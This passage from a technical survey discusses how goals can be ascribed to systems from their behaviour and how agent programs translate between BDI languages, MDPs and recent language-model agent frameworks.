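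A natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work. They describe behaviour by a pair consisting of a reward and a planner, where the planner is any rule that turns a reward into a policy, however badly. For a given policy π, three pairs are always available:

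- A perfect maximiser, with a reward for following π.
- A perfect minimiser, with a penalty for following π.
- A planner that ignores its reward and follows π, with a reward of zero.

Each pair can be written as a program for π plus a short, fixed piece of code. No other pair can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward also computes π. All three are therefore within a constant of the simplest possible description, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether the thermostat wants comfort and plans well, wants discomfort and plans badly, or wants nothing.

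### Consistent beliefs and fixed models

Requiring beliefs to update correctly doesn't exclude empty goals for deterministic machines with finitely many states. For any such machine, we can imagine a world whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state. Inputs arrive at random, and each input changes the copy just as it changes the machine. If the interpretation map assigns each machine state complete certainty that the copy is in the same state, these beliefs always update correctly. If the reward is 1 for the output that the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other, the machine is also optimal. It therefore satisfies both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions.

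Fixing the model of the world in advance rules out this construction. It also turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour in a known environment. But if the reward can depend on the action, we can still reward the system for whatever it does in each state.

Restricting the reward to outcomes has more effect. In the original thermostat's room, suppose the reward depends only on the next reading. There are eight deterministic policies, since the heater can be on or off at each of three readings. Consider the policy that heats a cold room and a hot room but not a comfortable one:

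1. Heating a cold room makes it comfortable, so reaching "comfortable" must be at least as good as staying at "cold".
2. Heating a hot room keeps it hot, so staying at "hot" must be at least as good as reaching "comfortable".
3. Not heating a comfortable room leads to "comfortable" with probability 0.8 and "cold" with probability 0.2, so this mixture must be at least as good as "hot".

All three can be true only if the three readings are equally good, which requires a constant reward. The opposite policy, which heats only a comfortable room, fails for a similar reason. Each of the other six policies, including one that leaves a cold room cold and keeps a hot room hot, is uniquely optimal for some reward on readings. Fixing the model and defining the reward on outcomes therefore rules out some policies, but not many in a small problem.

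### Demanding success in several environments

Testing a system in several environments is more effective. Suppose an engineer again swaps the wires for "on" and "off", and we look for a single reward on readings that makes the lookup table optimal both before and after the swap. The swap only changes the names of the actions, so each reading is worth as much to an optimal agent as before. Before the swap, the table warms a cold room and cools a hot one. Afterwards, it leaves the cold room cold and the hot room hot. If both behaviours are optimal, all readings must be equally good, so again only a constant reward fits. The reward maximiser adapts to the swap, so its original reward fits its behaviour both before and after.

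This test works only if we also fix the beliefs. Otherwise we can describe the table as an agent that wants a comfortable room and doesn't know about the new wiring. If the reward can depend on actions, we can also describe the table as wanting to press the button marked "on" whenever the room is cold. The behavioural framework of McGregor and colleagues allows both kinds of description, because it doesn't separate beliefs from goals or compare beliefs with the actual environment.

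The test can also be too strict. The table has no input that could reveal the swap, and an animal in a strange environment might fail for the same reason. A learner would need time to discover the new wiring, and its choices would look like mistakes until then. A fair test has to specify what information the system receives and how long it has to adapt. As with recovering a world model from a policy, the evidence comes from competence across many tasks, and few systems are competent enough to be exactly optimal.

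A system's origin can also help to choose between interpretations. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a designer's intentions or natural selection might be a reason to favour one of them, and Biehl and Virgo contrast their own definition with one by Kenton and colleagues (2022) that takes the system's creation into account. An engineer who knew about the swapped wires would have written a different table. The table's origin is therefore evidence of a goal, although its behaviour after the swap is not. However, the goal may be the engineer's rather than the system's.

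### Agents and devices

Dennett's own standard was that we should take the intentional stance when it lets us predict a system better than the alternatives do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison quantitative in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a device directly by how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by what it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than a device. They illustrate the method with the paths of an object moving in a grid world.

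Suppose a rover drives through a maze with 20 junctions, each with two exits. We can describe it as a device that follows a table listing one exit for each junction, with all 2²⁰ tables equally likely, or as an agent that takes the shortest route to one of 16 equally likely destinations. If we observe that it takes the shortest route to the same destination from every junction, and no other destination fits, this behaviour has probability 2⁻²⁰ under the device description and 2⁻⁴ under the agent description. Starting from even odds, we should now favour the agent description by 65,536 to 1. If the rover instead turns in a pattern that leads to no destination, its behaviour has probability zero under the agent description. This test can therefore classify a deterministic system as a device, which a test of optimality for some reward cannot do.

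However, the result depends on which descriptions we allow. Suppose an agent's only possible goals are to follow one of the 2²⁰ tables, and each goal is equally likely. Then the agent and device descriptions give every pattern the same probability, so no observation can favour either. If we instead allow any computer program as a device, a program that calculates the shortest route to the destination counts as one, and it is hardly longer than the description of the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies here. If both classes include everything computable, we can convert either kind of description into the other by adding at most a fixed amount to its length.

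McGregor and colleagues make a related objection, that the method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. This seriously limits any claim that the method discovers which systems are really agents. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the rover will do. If builders add a 21st junction, the agent description with 16 destinations predicts which exit the rover will take, while the table has no entry for it. Describing the rover as an agent whose goal is to follow the table gives no prediction for the new junction either. Describing it as a device that calculates routes would give the same prediction as the agent description with 16 destinations, but only because such a device contains a destination and a planner.

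## Can an agent program be carried from one agent language to another?

The goals of an observed rover are open to interpretation. Agent programming languages avoid this problem because the programmer writes the agent's beliefs and goals into the program. To carry such a program into another language, we need to preserve what it does with those beliefs and goals.

Most of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs describe the agent's situation, desires are states it would like to reach, and intentions are the states it has committed to reaching. The agent picks an intention, looks up a suitable plan in a library, and follows that plan until it has a reason to reconsider, rather than calculating the best action for every state.

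### From AgentSpeak(L) to 3APL

AgentSpeak(L) and 3APL are BDI languages whose programs consist mainly of rules for choosing plans. Hindriks, de Boer and colleagues (1998) translated AgentSpeak(L) into 3APL in *A Formal Embedding of AgentSpeak(L) in 3APL*. Suppose a program warms a room with two rules. To make a cold room warm, the agent first gets the window shut and then turns on the heater. To get an open window shut, it closes the window.

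```
AgentSpeak(L)                        3APL
+!warm : cold ← !shut, heat          warm ← cold | shut; heat
+!shut : open ← close                shut ← open | close
```

The rules differ only in notation, but the two languages represent unfinished work differently. A running AgentSpeak(L) agent has sets of beliefs, intentions and events. Each intention is a stack of plans, with each plan serving a subgoal of the one below it. When the agent reaches a subgoal, it places the intention in an event to signal that the subgoal needs a plan, then pushes that plan onto the stack. A running 3APL agent has only beliefs and goals, and a goal can be a whole program, such as "shut; heat".

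The translation first replaces each event with the intention inside it. It then flattens each stack into a sequence. The sequence starts with the top plan, followed by what remains of each plan below, leaving out the subgoal that the plan above is carrying out.

| AgentSpeak(L) step | Stack afterwards, top plan first | 3APL goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [!warm] | warm |
| Post an event for "warm" | unchanged, but held in an event | warm |
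| Push a plan | [!shut, heat] [!warm] | shut; heat |
| Post an event for "shut" | unchanged, but held in an event | shut; heat |
| Push a plan | [close] [!shut, heat] [!warm] | close; heat |
| Close the window | [ ] [!shut, heat] [!warm] | heat |
| Remove the finished plan | [heat] [!warm] | heat |
| Turn on the heater | [ ] [!warm] | finished |
| Remove the plan, then the intention | none | finished |

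AgentSpeak(L) takes nine steps and 3APL takes four, but in both the beliefs change only twice, when the agent closes the window and when it turns on the heater. Hindriks and colleagues treat the beliefs as the only observable part of an agent. They prove that the original and translated agents are bisimilar if we ignore steps that leave the beliefs unchanged. Following Felleisen, they also require the translation to work part by part. They conclude that 3APL is at least as expressive as AgentSpeak(L), and that events and stacks are bookkeeping that AgentSpeak(L) could do without.

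The proof needs a small repair because the definitions make the goals a set. Suppose an agent has the goals "greet" and "signal", and its plan for each is to press a lamp's switch. In AgentSpeak(L), the stacks for the two goals stay distinct, so the agent presses the switch twice and the lamp ends up as it started. If the 3APL agent expands both goals before acting, both become "press", but the set holds only one copy, so the agent presses the switch once. Allowing duplicate goals fixes this.

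The result covers only what the agents can do. Hindriks and colleagues leave out the functions that AgentSpeak(L) uses to select among plans and intentions, because they regard these as part of the interpreter. If two plans would both warm the room, the original and translated agents have the same options but may choose differently. The formal semantics also includes only the events that an agent generates for its own subgoals, so it doesn't cover a rule such as "when someone opens the window, close it".

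Flattening the stack also removes the reason for each step. The goal "close; heat" doesn't record that the agent closes the window to achieve the goal "shut". If the window jams, an agent with the stack could return to "shut" and try another plan. AgentSpeak(L) as formalised doesn't backtrack in this way, so the translation loses nothing that the agent uses. It would lose something if a later version of the language added backtracking.

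A 3APL rule can replace a whole plan the agent has already adopted, for example by exchanging "shut; heat" for "light a fire" when the heater is broken. Hindriks and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that AgentSpeak(L) can't simulate such rules, which would make 3APL strictly more expressive.

### From ConGolog to 3APL

ConGolog, a language for programming robots, defines what a program does by logical axioms about situations. A situation is the complete history of actions since the start. A 3APL agent has only its current beliefs, so a translation has to replace a history with a state. Hindriks, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *An Embedding of ConGolog in 3APL*, do this for programs in which the preconditions and effects of every action depend only on the current situation. A method by Lin and Reiter then computes the new beliefs from the old ones and the latest action.

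The translation from ConGolog to 3APL leaves actions, tests and sequences unchanged and turns each procedure into a rule without a condition. ConGolog's instruction to pick some x and run a program with it becomes "random(x)", which assigns x a guessed value, followed by the translated program. ConGolog can also run one program only while another is blocked. 3APL had no operator for this, so Hindriks and colleagues added one, and the full result applies to the extended language.

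Hindriks and colleagues prove that a sequential program can perform an action and leave a certain part of the program still to run exactly when its translation can do the same after some silent steps. A silent step guesses a value or replaces a procedure call with the procedure's body. Parallel programs require an extra argument because one program may take silent steps just before the other acts. They show that the order of these steps doesn't affect the beliefs the agent can reach.

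The embedding requires four conditions.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The beliefs settle every question about the current situation | The robot should enter if a door is unlocked and knock if it isn't, but it doesn't know which. ConGolog's axioms imply that one branch can run, while 3APL can run neither. |
| Every object has a name | The only named box isn't red. ConGolog leaves open whether the robot can pick a red box, while 3APL rules it out. |
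| Every procedure reaches an action or a test within a fixed number of calls | 3APL may expand a call forever, while ConGolog ignores a call that never leads to an action or a test. |
| No expression has a value that changes with the situation, such as "the nearest floor" | A lift sets off for the floor that was nearest when it received the call. To find out later which floor that was, it has to consult an earlier situation. |

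The third condition is unavoidable for a language that runs on a computer. An interpreter would have to solve the halting problem to ignore every call that never produces a result, and no program can do that.

Even under these conditions, the translated program can get stuck where the original would not. Suppose a robot must pick and lift a red box, and only one of ten boxes is red. In ConGolog, picking the box and testing its colour form a single step, which is possible only for the red box. The translation first guesses a box and then tests it, so a uniform guess fails nine times out of ten. The theorem still holds because silent steps count only if they lead to an action or a successful test. A 3APL interpreter must therefore be able to undo a wrong guess. Hindriks and colleagues note that ConGolog normally backtracks, while 3APL commits to a choice once it has executed an action, but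 neither language's semantics requires its usual behaviour.

### From policies to plans

Plans also have a counterpart in decision theory. *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models* (Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, 2002) used BDI concepts to make POMDPs more intuitive for designers to specify. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) builds on that work. It gives the BDI agent and the MDP agent the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and matches the BDI agent's beliefs to a distribution over states, which leaves the question of how intentions relate to policies.

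For Simari and Parsons, an intention is a state the agent has committed to reaching, and its plan is a fixed sequence of actions. The plan "obeys" a policy if it prescribes the same action as the policy in every state the agent expects to pass through. Any policy yields such plans. We follow the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until we reach a state whose value is a local maximum, and we take that state as the intention.

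A BDI agent that chooses its own plans follows an optimal policy only under stricter conditions. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent must choose the intention and the plan with the highest reward and break ties as the policy does. It must also discount rewards in the same way as the MDP. Simari and Parsons suggest dividing the reward at step i by i, though they allow other rules. Under this rule, a reward of 1 at the first step is better than 1.5 at the second, which counts as 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward counts as 1.35, so the MDP agent waits for it.

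Simari and Parsons extend the result to uncertain outcomes by requiring the agent to choose both its intention and its plan by expected utility. But the best fixed plan may not obey the best policy. In the two-step problem from the discussion of active inference, the optimal policy starts with action A, but the best fixed plan starts with B because a fixed plan can't adapt to the state that A leads to. The agent would choose A if it judged plans assuming it would replan optimally later, but this would require solving the MDP first. Extending the result to POMDPs with belief states has the same problem.

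They acknowledge a related difficulty for practical BDI agents. The agent chooses an intention before it makes a plan, so it has to pick the best one without knowing how likely it is to succeed or how many resources that would take.

### From plans to policies, and the loss of commitment

In the reverse direction, Simari and Parsons assign increasing values to the states along a plan's path. For a plan with two actions and a utility of 1, the first state gets 1, the second 2 and the goal 3. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, then calculates values for the other states, so an agent that has strayed from the path can return to it.

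They propose using the marks as rewards, but this can make the agent go in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rider did. Suppose the first planned action gives a reward of 1, the second gives 2, and reaching the goal gives 3 and ends the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, completing the plan is worth 5.23. If the agent can step back from the second state to the first for a reward of 0, alternating between the first action and the step back forever is worth 5.26. To prevent this, we can fix the planned actions and use value iteration only for the remaining states.

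Simari and Parsons also claim that their algorithm turns any set of plans into a policy that agrees with all of them. This is impossible if two plans prescribe different actions in the same state. For example, a courier in a corridor of five cells may intend to deliver a parcel to the left end or the right end. In the middle cell, the courier should go left or right depending on that intention, but a deterministic policy based only on the cell always gives the same action. Adding the intention to the state gives ten states instead of five and removes the conflict.

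Simari and Parsons recognise part of this problem when they describe the resulting policy as a "snapshot" that may become invalid when the agent changes its intention. To capture an agent's behaviour in every state, they propose letting it deliberate in each one and recording the action it chooses. This takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP. It also removes the agent's commitment to its plans, because each recorded action is what the agent would do if it reconsidered in that state instead of continuing with an earlier plan.

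An MDP agent loses no expected reward by giving up commitment, because some optimal policy always depends only on the current state. A BDI agent benefits from commitment because it doesn't have to deliberate at every step, a saving that matters more in large problems. In their 2011 book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, Simari and Parsons compare the two kinds of agent in TileWorld, a simulated grid in which the agent has to fill holes. The MDP agent did consistently better in small worlds, but not in large ones where it could only approximate the solution.

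### Agents built on language models

Developers now often define an agent in a configuration file that names a language model, the tools the agent may use and a limit on its steps. In *$\lambda_A$*, Liu (2026) proposes a common language for such agents, based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions. A call to the model is a function from text to text, and a loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds. Liu proves that a loop stops within this limit if every call inside it returns. Liu also proves that a well-typed program either produces a result of the right type or fails an explicit check.

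Liu also claims that LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, the OpenAI SDK and Dify are fragments of this calculus. The evidence is weaker than a bisimulation proof. Proving that the translation preserves meaning would require a formal semantics for the frameworks' configuration files, and Liu notes that none exists. Liu instead ran 125 tests with a real model, plus eight common agent designs, and all gave the expected output. The typing rules also assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but Liu's example file uses a setting that makes answers vary.

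A configuration file often doesn't contain the whole agent. Liu's checker flagged 94.1% of 835 files from GitHub as structurally incomplete. Of 50 reported errors checked by hand, 23 were false alarms because program code or an environment variable supplied the missing part. A translator that reads only the files would therefore translate many agents incompletely.

Banu (2026), in *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture*, compiles the software around a model into configurations for Swarms, DeerFlow, Ralph, Scion and LangGraph, using the category-theoretic framework of de los Riscos and colleagues. The design includes certificates, each with a claim, its parameters and evidence that a program can recheck. For example, a certificate may claim that the system serves critical operations under any load. Banu reports that three kinds of certificate passed the recheck in all five targets.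 But compiling to DeerFlow and Ralph changed the workflow graph, and DeerFlow routed the work through a central hub.

The recheck confirms that the compiler has copied the claim, parameters and evidence correctly and that the evidence still supports the claim. It doesn't test whether the model's answers are correct or how the model behaves. Banu's only experiment with real models used two models and one task, and tested whether the system handed poor work to a stronger model. The LangGraph version calls the original system's code at each stage, which is a sensible way to avoid errors but makes agreement with the original unsurprising. Banu adopted this approach after an attempt to rewrite the logic for LangGraph took ten rounds of code review to match the original's behaviour.
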